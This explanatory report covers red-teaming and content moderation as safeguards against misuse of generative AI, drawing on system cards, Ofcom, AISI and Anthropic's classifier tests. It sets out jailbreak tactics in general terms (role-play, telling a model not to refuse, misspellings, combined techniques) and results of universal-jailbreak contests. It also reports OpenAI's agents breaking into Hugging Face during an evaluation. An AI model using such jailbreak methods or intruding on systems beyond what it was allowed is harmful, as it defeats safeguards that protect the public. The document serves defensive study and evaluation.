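# Red-teaming before release and content moderation after release as safeguards against misuse of generative AI

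## What are red-teaming before release and moderation after release?

Companies that offer generative AI tools use red-teaming and content moderation to try to keep people from misusing them. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request, known as a prompt. Red-teaming is a structured test, done mostly before release, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find out how someone could get the tool to do harm. Ex-post content moderation is everything the company does after release to detect misuse and act on it, including filtering live traffic, banning accounts and removing content.

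Misuse means that a person uses a tool to cause harm or break the law. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith, the harm it causes is not misuse, because nobody intended it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra similarly distinguishes harm caused by misuse from harm caused by misalignment, in which the model itself acts against the wishes of the people who built or use it.

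Fraud is probably the most ordinary example of misuse. A swindler who once wrote each message by hand can now have a chatbot write thousands, each tailored to its victim. Another example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* that, without safeguards, the tool's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

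Generative AI can also help with cyberattacks, such as by writing malware or finding holes in other people's software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The gravest misuse is help with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards meant to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm. Image generators raise concern too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that testers asked the tool for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and that a bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially useful.

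In most of these cases, an innocent person might send much the same request. A security engineer and an attacker both want to know where the flaw in the software is, so a safeguard that stops the attacker will sometimes stop the engineer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the flagship model's cyber safeguards, which block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones did, also get in the way of some benign users.

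### Where safeguards sit

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Given a prompt, it computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Image models also learn from examples, but they use different calculations to turn a prompt into a picture. Nobody writes a model's answers in advance or can tell from its parameters everything it might produce, so developers have to test it by trying it out. They also add safeguards, which are any measures that make misuse harder.

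One safeguard is built into the model itself. After a model's general training, developers train it further to decline certain requests. Claude, Anthropic's model family, learns in this way to recognise attempts to create malicious code or fraudulent content, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Refusal training can fail, and people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block.

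Companies therefore put filters around the model as well. A filter is usually a classifier, a program that scores a prompt, an output or a conversation for how likely it is to break a rule. When a user sends a request to ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first compares it with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. A second model, the monitor, then checks all text and images before they reach the image generator, and checks any resulting image before the user sees it. For text, OpenAI has added classifiers that track the internal activity of some GPT-5.6 models and can stop an unsafe answer partway through.

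Finally, a provider can act on the account by warning the user, or by suspending or closing the account. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. A provider can also limit what particular users can do with a model. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, and for GPT-5.6 the company reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for defenders it trusts.

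Figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 show why companies combine these layers. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated 3,112 images from them and judged that 685 broke its rules. The check on the prompt would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the check on the image 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27 uncaught. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have passed both, so the checks seem to share some weaknesses.

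In the tool's slower "thinking" mode, the two checks together caught only 87.5% of the forbidden images. But OpenAI had trained that mode to turn bad requests into harmless images, and 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. In both modes, about 99% of the images were either harmless or blocked, so the thinking mode's training made up for its weaker filtering, at least on prompts that OpenAI had written itself.

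Filters and account controls work only where the provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without these safeguards. Only the refusal training is built into the downloaded model, and further training can remove it.

### From war games to AI labs

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) traces the practice of appointing someone to argue the other side to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, military wargames and the "tiger teams" that assessed the reliability of aerospace vehicles. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the later term "red-teaming" to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States.

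Computer security adopted red-teaming and came to accept the hackers who were good at it. In the 1980s the press and governments portrayed hackers as criminals. In 1998 the US Senate invited a hacker collective, L0pht, to testify on the need for stronger security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws. Security professionals came to distinguish red-teaming, which examines a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, from penetration testing, in which experts look for ways into a particular target and measure the risk.

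That distinction has caused some disagreement over AI. Most red-teaming of generative models consists of entering prompts, by hand or with a program, and adapting them to the model's responses. Practitioners from older kinds of red-teaming often told Singh and colleagues that this use of the name ignores what other fields had learned. One of them described the old job as telling an organisation that it needed a risk assessment, which is different from attacking a model.

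Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and had it look for offensive or false output as well as security holes. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, other developers published their own red-teaming work. DeepMind used a language model to write the test cases. OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its model and let them decide what counted as harmful.

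The term "AI red-teaming" entered US policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The flaws could include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that the definition went beyond security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. Feffer and colleagues thought it strikingly vague, since it left open which risks such a test can catch, who besides the developers should take part and what should happen to the findings. The order treated adversarial methods as usual but optional, but testing for misuse requires someone to play the adversary.

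The definition is no longer in force because President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through another order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation also ended the instruction that developers of the most powerful models report their red-team results to the government. Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, does not define red-teaming. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

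### From social media to AI providers

Content moderation developed on social media, where platforms decide which posts stay up and which come down (Gahntz, 2023, *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*). These platforms depended on users' posts, which were too numerous for staff to check in real time. So they asked users to flag bad posts, wrote programs to detect them and outsourced much of the remaining review to cheaper workers abroad. Flagging never worked especially well, because it forces complaints into fixed categories such as harassment or hate speech, and organised groups can abuse it.

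AI providers adopted much of social networks' moderation tools and practices, including written usage policies, automated detectors and account bans. But an AI provider judges what its own product wrote at a user's request, rather than what users wrote themselves. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that such output needs a higher standard because the public can take it as the company's own speech. An AI provider can also prevent content from being created, which a social network mostly cannot do. Early attempts at this were sometimes crude. Gahntz reports that the image generator Midjourney for a time banned a list of words about the human reproductive system, so a prompt containing "cervix" produced no image.

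The phrase "ex post", Latin for "from afterwards", is ambiguous because it can mean after the tool's release or after an output reaches the user. All moderation of live use is ex post in the first sense, but much of it is not in the second. ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, blocks some requests before generating an image and some images before the user sees them. Some moderation is ex post in both senses. Where biological misuse is the concern, automated systems and human reviewers go back over conversations, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. The contrast with red-teaming depends on the first sense, so a live filter counts as ex-post moderation even if it acts before the user sees anything. Refusal training is also a safeguard, but it is not ex post because the company does it before release, although Gahntz counts it as moderation too. The second sense still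 matters in practice because blocking an output can prevent a harm, whereas banning an account afterwards can only prevent further harm.

Red-teaming can also continue after release. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across a set of forbidden requests. It also committed to continuing its automated red-teaming for as long as the models are in use.

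Moderation by a tool's provider also differs from moderation by the platform where an output spreads. Suppose someone makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague with an image tool and posts it on a social network. The tool's provider has the prompt, the picture and the account history, and can close the account, but it cannot delete the copies. The network can delete the post, but it does not have the prompt and may not know which tool, if any, made the picture. Marks of origin help somewhat. For example, OpenAI attaches provenance metadata to images from ChatGPT Images 2.5 and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

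Other companies operate between these two. Developers who build a model into their own apps can add precautions, as Snapchat did for its chatbot. Sites that host models can restrict access to them. In 2022 Hugging Face, the best known of these sites, blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the troll board 4chan, after finding no way to ensure that people would use the model only for research.

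### What could happen and what does happen

Red-teamers and moderators differ most in what they can know. Before release, only a few people have used the tool, so a red team has to ask what could happen with it. The company can then act on the answer before anyone is harmed. When Anthropic tested a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, the company built new ways to detect this and an option to switch the feature off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. But the testers supply the prompts, and OpenAI cautions that the rates it measures on its adversarial image prompts do not represent how often such prompts arise in real traffic.

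Moderators see what users actually do, and roughly how often. They can also notice patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic, for example, summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which helps it spot automated influence operations whose separate steps look harmless. But moderators can learn about a misuse only after someone attempts it, which is acceptable for spam but not for a biological weapon.

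Some methods combine elements of both. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested it on real conversations between users and the previous model. It had the new model write a new final reply to each conversation and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. However, conversations with an older model reveal little about what people will try once a newer model can do more.

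Companies now cite testing and moderation together as proof of care because, after a harm, people ask whether the company should have foreseen it and whether it acted once it could have known. Test results help a company answer the first question, and moderation records help with the second. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed its jailbreak tests and its monitoring side by side. Anthropic's public account of its voluntary commitments names outside bodies that have tested its models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, with no user intending harm. OpenAI responded that retrospective tests led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the incident, and that it had since added stronger refusal training and monitoring. These are the companies' own accounts. Feffer and colleagues, who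 examined six red-teaming exercises and the public comments on the 2023 order, concluded that public talk of red-teaming did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. The organisers of only three of the six exercises had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

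## What does a red team test for, and how does it work?

A red-team exercise can range from one person checking a few kinds of harm to hundreds of people working for months. The most useful general outline is in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, which interviewed experts, talked to companies and took part in some exercises. Ofcom found no agreed industry standard but identified four usual stages. First, a company assembles a team and decides what to test. Second, the team writes attack prompts and enters them into the model. Third, it works out which prompts produced something harmful. Finally, the company acts on the findings.

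Ofcom illustrates the work with a hypothetical case. A large social media service, used mainly by children, wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and first tests it for content about eating disorders. One AI specialist, one specialist in the harm and ten technologists spend 143 person-days on this: 43 on planning, 55 on running the attacks, 30 on analysis and 15 on the report. Ofcom left out computing costs, which it expected to be small for most services, and the cost of fixing any problems the team found, which depends on the results.

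### Choosing what to test for

In an open-ended exercise, testers explore a model for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody expected, while in a targeted exercise they start from a list of harms. For example, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered outside hackers a reward for each flaw they found in its AI features, and gave them about a hundred descriptions of images that its terms of service and community guidelines forbid.

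Past misuse also suggests what to test. Ofcom's imaginary service looks at the eating-disorder content that users have met elsewhere on its platform, and asks the chatbot's original developer what earlier tests found. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) of Scale AI, a company that tests models for others, recommend testing a model as a coding agent, which writes and runs code, because attackers use models that way. They cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Some categories also come from law. The UK's Online Safety Act gives priority to protecting children from pornography and from content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, so a service with young users can start by testing for these.

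For the most serious misuse, developers write a threat model, which describes who might misuse the tool, for what purpose, with what skill and resources, and by what steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) considers both a novice who tries to make a known pathogen and an expert who tries to create a new one. OpenAI asked specialists where such people would get stuck. It believes the novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. In its written tests for this threat, OpenAI therefore asks the model to troubleshoot failed experiments.

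The threat model also affects which failures OpenAI considers serious. The company reasons that a novice would need tailored help repeatedly, so it worries less about a single bad answer that slips past one safeguard. If one answer can get an attacker past the main obstacle, OpenAI will have rated some serious failures as minor. Few outsiders can check this reasoning, because the company shows its detailed biological scenarios only to selected third parties. That restriction is reasonable because the scenarios could help an attacker.

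In cybersecurity, OpenAI prepares for three disasters: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. It asks whether the model would reduce the expertise, time or money that an attacker needs. It also looks at whole operations, because someone can split the work across several sessions and accounts so that each piece looks permissible.

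Testers also have to decide which harms deserve the most attention. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates its misuse testing on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities because they could cause harm on a particularly large scale. OpenAI puts biology ahead of chemistry for similar reasons, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology. Ranking harms by the worst possible outcome is defensible, but a company that ranked them by how many people they already affect would probably start with fraud or sexual deepfakes.

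The choice of advisers has a similar effect. OpenAI refined its biological threat models with the help of 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists, who met for two days. They would know which laboratory steps are hard, but probably not much about ethnic hatred. ActiveFence, another testing firm, used native speakers for an exercise in seven languages, and its Bengali prompts included anti-Hindu phrases used by Bangladeshi Muslim nationalists. A team of English-speaking generalists would be unlikely to think of trying those phrases.

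The digital-rights group CDT (2024) urged the US government's AI safety institute to recommend that developers include subject-matter experts in red teams and let the teams work in realistic deployment settings. A developer cannot foresee every setting in which its model will be used, so companies that build the model into their own products often test it again with their own users in mind. They have more reason to do so if the developer keeps some of its test results private.

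### Capability, safeguards and uplift

A team also has to decide which question its test should answer. It may want to know whether the model can do a harmful task at all, whether the safeguards stop a user from getting it to do so, or whether its help would make a real difference to an attacker. People often confuse these questions, but each needs its own experiment.

Testers measure capability with the safeguards off, because otherwise they could not tell a model that refuses from one that does not know. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and had them try to break into a practice network called Zero Energy. The network's design had passed a security review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. Both models solved it. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as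 in public products. The test therefore showed that the models can find their own way into such a network, but not whether an ordinary customer could get them to do it.

Refusals can greatly lower a model's score on a capability test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and set the threshold at 80%, the consensus score of human experts. The model scored 63.3%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. For tests of more advanced biological skills, it also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse in this way.

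Testers also vary the model's reasoning effort. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at the maximum effort to see the most the models could do, and safety tests at the lowest settings because those account for the vast majority of use. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that even at full effort, a test can miss abilities that better prompts, longer runs or further training would bring out.

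To test the safeguards, the team turns them back on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, sent GPT-6 Astra a set of requests it had already sorted into harmful ones the system should refuse and benign ones it should answer. The system refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused only 66.2% of the harmful requests but allowed 99% of the benign ones, so the gain in safety came with some loss of usefulness.

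A safeguard test can cover the whole system or a single layer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures cover only the model's own refusals, and an attacker using the public product would also have to get past the classifiers around the model.

The hardest question to answer is whether the model's help makes a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model may explain a dangerous procedure perfectly and still provide little uplift if a search engine would have helped the user as much. An uplift study therefore needs human participants and a comparison group without the model.

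In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

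Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The trial detected no uplift, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

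Other results from the trial somewhat favour the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore seems likely to provide a modest benefit and unlikely to provide a very large one.

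The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos demonstrate the manual steps. But the study used models from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

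Studies in real laboratories remain rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot that compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone. Tests on a computer are easier to arrange, but they cannot show whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 10 novices from fields such as philosophy and English to answer written questions, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds to do programming tasks.

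Companies therefore often have to decide without a current uplift study. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help towards making a biological weapon because the model passed three of OpenAI's four written tests. The company calls this a precaution and says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

### Preparing and running the attacks

Once the team has its question, it invents people who might use the tool and writes prompts for them. Ofcom found three common kinds of scenario. In the first, an ordinary user comes across harmful content by accident, which is not misuse. In the second, testers imitate a fraudster or a terrorist group. In the third, they try to get past a filter, for instance by misspelling words. Testers may also ask the model to play a character, tell it not to refuse, or hide the request among distractions. Models that resist one technique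 often fail when testers combine several.

Ofcom distinguishes red-teaming from benchmark tests, which put the same questions to every model. This makes models easier to compare. Red-teamers adapt, so if an approach seems to work, they can spend the rest of their time on it. Developers use both methods, and several of the results above come from fixed sets of questions.

Different red-teamers find different problems. Domain experts can judge whether an answer would really work. In one biosecurity test, a version of GPT-6 Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and found possible problems with its efficiency and reliability that the score alone would not have shown, which left its practical value uncertain. But experts' time is limited and expensive. For GPT-4, OpenAI invited 50 experts to spend 10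 to 40 hours each and reportedly paid about $100 an hour, whereas Anthropic paid crowdworkers $15 to $20.

Outside contractors who test one release after another learn a company's policies and safeguards. Four private firms attacked GPT-6 Astra using both human testers and automated methods. OpenAI let them see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could probe weak points far more systematically than an ordinary user could. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. However, contractors depend on the developer for their fees and access.

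Government institutes have no product to sell and can set their own priorities. AISI has tested models from several developers before and after release, and it can test successive models with the same demanding exercise, as it did with Zero Energy. Institutes are probably best at testing for threats to national security, where few companies have the necessary expertise. They are less likely to look for the everyday abuse that affects a particular app.

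Members of the public add variety to the testing. One of Snap's safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got around the filters through creativity and persistence. Meta opened its Llama 2 model to testers at a demonstration day at the Royal Society in London. A company can also keep paying the public for reports after release. However, testing with large groups can be slow, and Anthropic needed eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also had less training than specialists to tell whether a technical answer was dangerous.

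Automated programs can test on a much larger scale. In Ofcom's hypothetical example, the team writes its first prompts by hand, and a language model turns them into 10,000 variations. OpenAI's attacking programs can also hold a conversation with the model and change tactics in response to its replies. In one part of the automated testing for GPT-6 Astra, the model under attack alone used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The attacking programs often had access to the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards followed, which no outsider has. Such programs are good at finding small changes of wording that defeat a safeguard, and at checking whether one jailbreak works on many requests.

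A model can also learn to resist one attacker's usual methods without becoming safer in general. To check for this, OpenAI generated half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker not used in training.

### Scoring the results

The simplest score is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that get the model to produce the harmful content being tested for. It means little unless the testers have agreed beforehand what counts as a success. Ofcom advises companies to define the harm, collect examples of content that does and doesn't meet the definition, and set a threshold above which they will call the model unsafe.

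At Scale AI, Oathout and colleagues start with a list of eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Graders then give each conversation two scores. The first covers what the user asked for, and they assign it before reading the answer because a prompt looks more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. The second covers how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, which they estimate from what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code only has to choose a target, while one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

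Together, the two scores give the severity. If the model writes a working scanner, a program that looks for weaknesses, the finding is of medium severity when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, since three harmless-looking answers may together form a tool, and they disregard cover stories such as a claim to be a professional tester. Scale AI's second score, which it calls "uplift", is a grader's estimate, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people could actually do.

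OpenAI rates jailbreaks by first assessing how much forbidden help they unlock. If a jailbreak unlocks more than before, OpenAI then checks how much it has damaged the model's abilities, because a jailbreak that gets the model to comply may also make its answers worse. A jailbreak gets a low rating if those answers are useless. For cybersecurity, OpenAI checks for damage by rerunning a standard test of attack skills on the jailbroken model.

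A pass-or-fail score can hide why a model's answer was harmless. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates a real refusal from an answer in which the model did not understand the request. Both are harmless today, but a model that does not understand a dangerous request may comply once it becomes more capable.

Scores also depend on who or what assigns them. One developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken pictures of belly buttons for sexual content. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and one interviewee said they often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours.

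Testers also have to count needless refusals as failures, because a score for harmful requests alone would favour a model that refused everything. Oathout and colleagues write one topic in four ways and check that the model's caution rises with the risk. They consider this especially important in cybersecurity, where most people who ask for help are developers, students and defenders. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of severe requests safely and GPT-6 Astra handled 99.8%, but the share of benign requests answered without needless refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

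Whether a refusal is needless depends on who is asking. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that call for a working demonstration of a security flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a version of OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completes 92%. The tasks are much the same, but OpenAI wants the model to refuse strangers and regards refusing a defender as a failure.

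### Fixing and retesting

A red team finds problems for others to fix. In Ofcom's hypothetical case, the team discovers that the chatbot is especially prone to producing distressing images and that role-play prompts work well against it. The team reports this to senior managers, who order stronger filters and delay the launch until these are in place. A company can also retrain the model, extend its future tests or restrict the product. OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which imitates voices, after small tests showed a high risk of misuse.

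Experts told Ofcom that companies sometimes skip this stage because they are eager to launch. One said that a company is less likely to fix a weakness that appears only after a long exchange, say more than 20 turns, because ordinary users do not behave like that. That may be a fair reason when the concern is accidental harm, but it is a poor one for misuse, because a determined attacker may well spend hours on the attempt.

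After a fix, the team has to attack the model again. OpenAI's searches on GPT-6 Astra found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and the company added protections and kept testing them. It also keeps jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs them against each new model, a practice known as regression testing. Contractors give OpenAI the full record of each successful attack so that the company can repeat it. Repeating old attacks shows only whether those attacks still work, so the team also needs new and altered ones. Ofcom recommends reassessing a model after every major change, including changes made after release.

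### The UK institute's five principles

Ofcom's stages describe how to run an exercise, but not how much evidence a company needs before it can rely on its safeguards. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* addresses that problem with five principles that also serve as steps, and comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

A developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* shows how to derive this from a usage policy. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. This requirement places an obligation on the company rather than its customers, and a test can show that the company has failed to meet it. AISI advises developers to also state which attackers they have in mind and what they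 are assuming.

Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop people with access from getting harmful help, and others deny certain people access. The plan should also include maintenance to keep these safeguards effective as attacks change. The scheme does not cover measures against theft of the model.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough. It can red-team the whole system or single parts of it, run fixed sets of prompts, or use automated attacks. AISI considers it important that outsiders either produce the evidence or check the developer's evidence. Under the fourth principle, the developer should also plan to reassess the safeguards regularly after release, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

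Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI encourages developers to show this reasoning to outside reviewers and to publish a version, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* contains an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects test results to a decision about whether a system is safe enough.

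The requirement set at the start is probably the weak point. No developer can honestly promise to prevent all misuse. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this type, and aims to ensure that finding them takes an attacker considerable time and effort. A realistic requirement would therefore have to specify how much effort an attack should take, and by whom. AISI leaves developers to derive that from their own policies and commitments, so a company that sets a weak requirement could follow all five steps and still release a poorly protected tool.

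## What do red-team results show, and what can they not show?

Published safeguard tests show that some systems are far harder to break than others, and that a well-defended one can withstand thousands of hours of attack. They do not show that any system is secure, and some that resisted attack in one test have been broken in another.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of tests of a single set of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one that checks what a user sends and one that checks what the model writes back. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model then writes examples of both, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

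Anthropic built these classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like OpenAI, it expects a novice to need help with many steps, and it adds that a novice could not tell which answers were wrong.

Anthropic paid for the first test and ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for people who report security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model compared each answer with those of an unguarded model, and the answer counted if it scored at least half as well.

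The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours red-teaming (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, for example by giving very long answers, so the scores may understate the classifiers' strength.

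However, the version that people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. Anthropic then built an improved version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It let through 4.4% of a large set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers. But in the paper, this version faced only automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming therefore tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate, and combining the two results overstates the evidence for the product.

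Sharma and colleagues also use a simple model to argue that partial success helps an attacker little. They assume an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps in a long process. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer to every one is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes all steps are equally hard, which the test contradicts. Testers succeeded on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere. The model is best read as an illustration, which is how Sharma and colleagues describe it.

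In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic web page, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

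Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try it out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off. Both points are fair, but real attackers are not limited to a week, and some would have more at stake than a prize.

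### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement that Anthropic developed after further attacks exposed weaknesses in the original design. The old classifiers judged the user's request and the model's answer separately, whereas the new system evaluates the answer in the context of the request. To save money, a lightweight detector first checks the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier.

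Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a classifier system that adds roughly 1% to computing costs. Anthropic ran it silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month and found that it would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. In a programme that Anthropic ran with HackerOne's support, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one high-risk flaw, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and no universal jailbreak.

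The improvements in cost and refusal rate are large, and a month of real traffic is good evidence for the refusal rate. The improvement in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare systems by the number of high-risk flaws found per thousand attempts: 0.019 for the old design, 0.009 for an intermediate one and 0.005 for the final one. These rates are based on 13 flaws, five and one, respectively. If the final system were no better than the intermediate one, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one flaw. If it were no better than the old design, the chance would have been about 12%.

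Experts also did better than the reward programme's results suggested. No participant found a universal jailbreak that made the intermediate system answer in as much detail as an unguarded model. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's shorter web summary doesn't mention the experts' jailbreaks.

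### Four companies compared

A company that tests only its own models can show that the new one is better than the last, but not how it compares with a competitor's. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, compared the flagship models of four companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations on the models, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

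The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To reduce the amount of testing, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per area. They dropped those that failed on more than half, tested the rest on 24 new requests, and ran the combinations that passed both rounds on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

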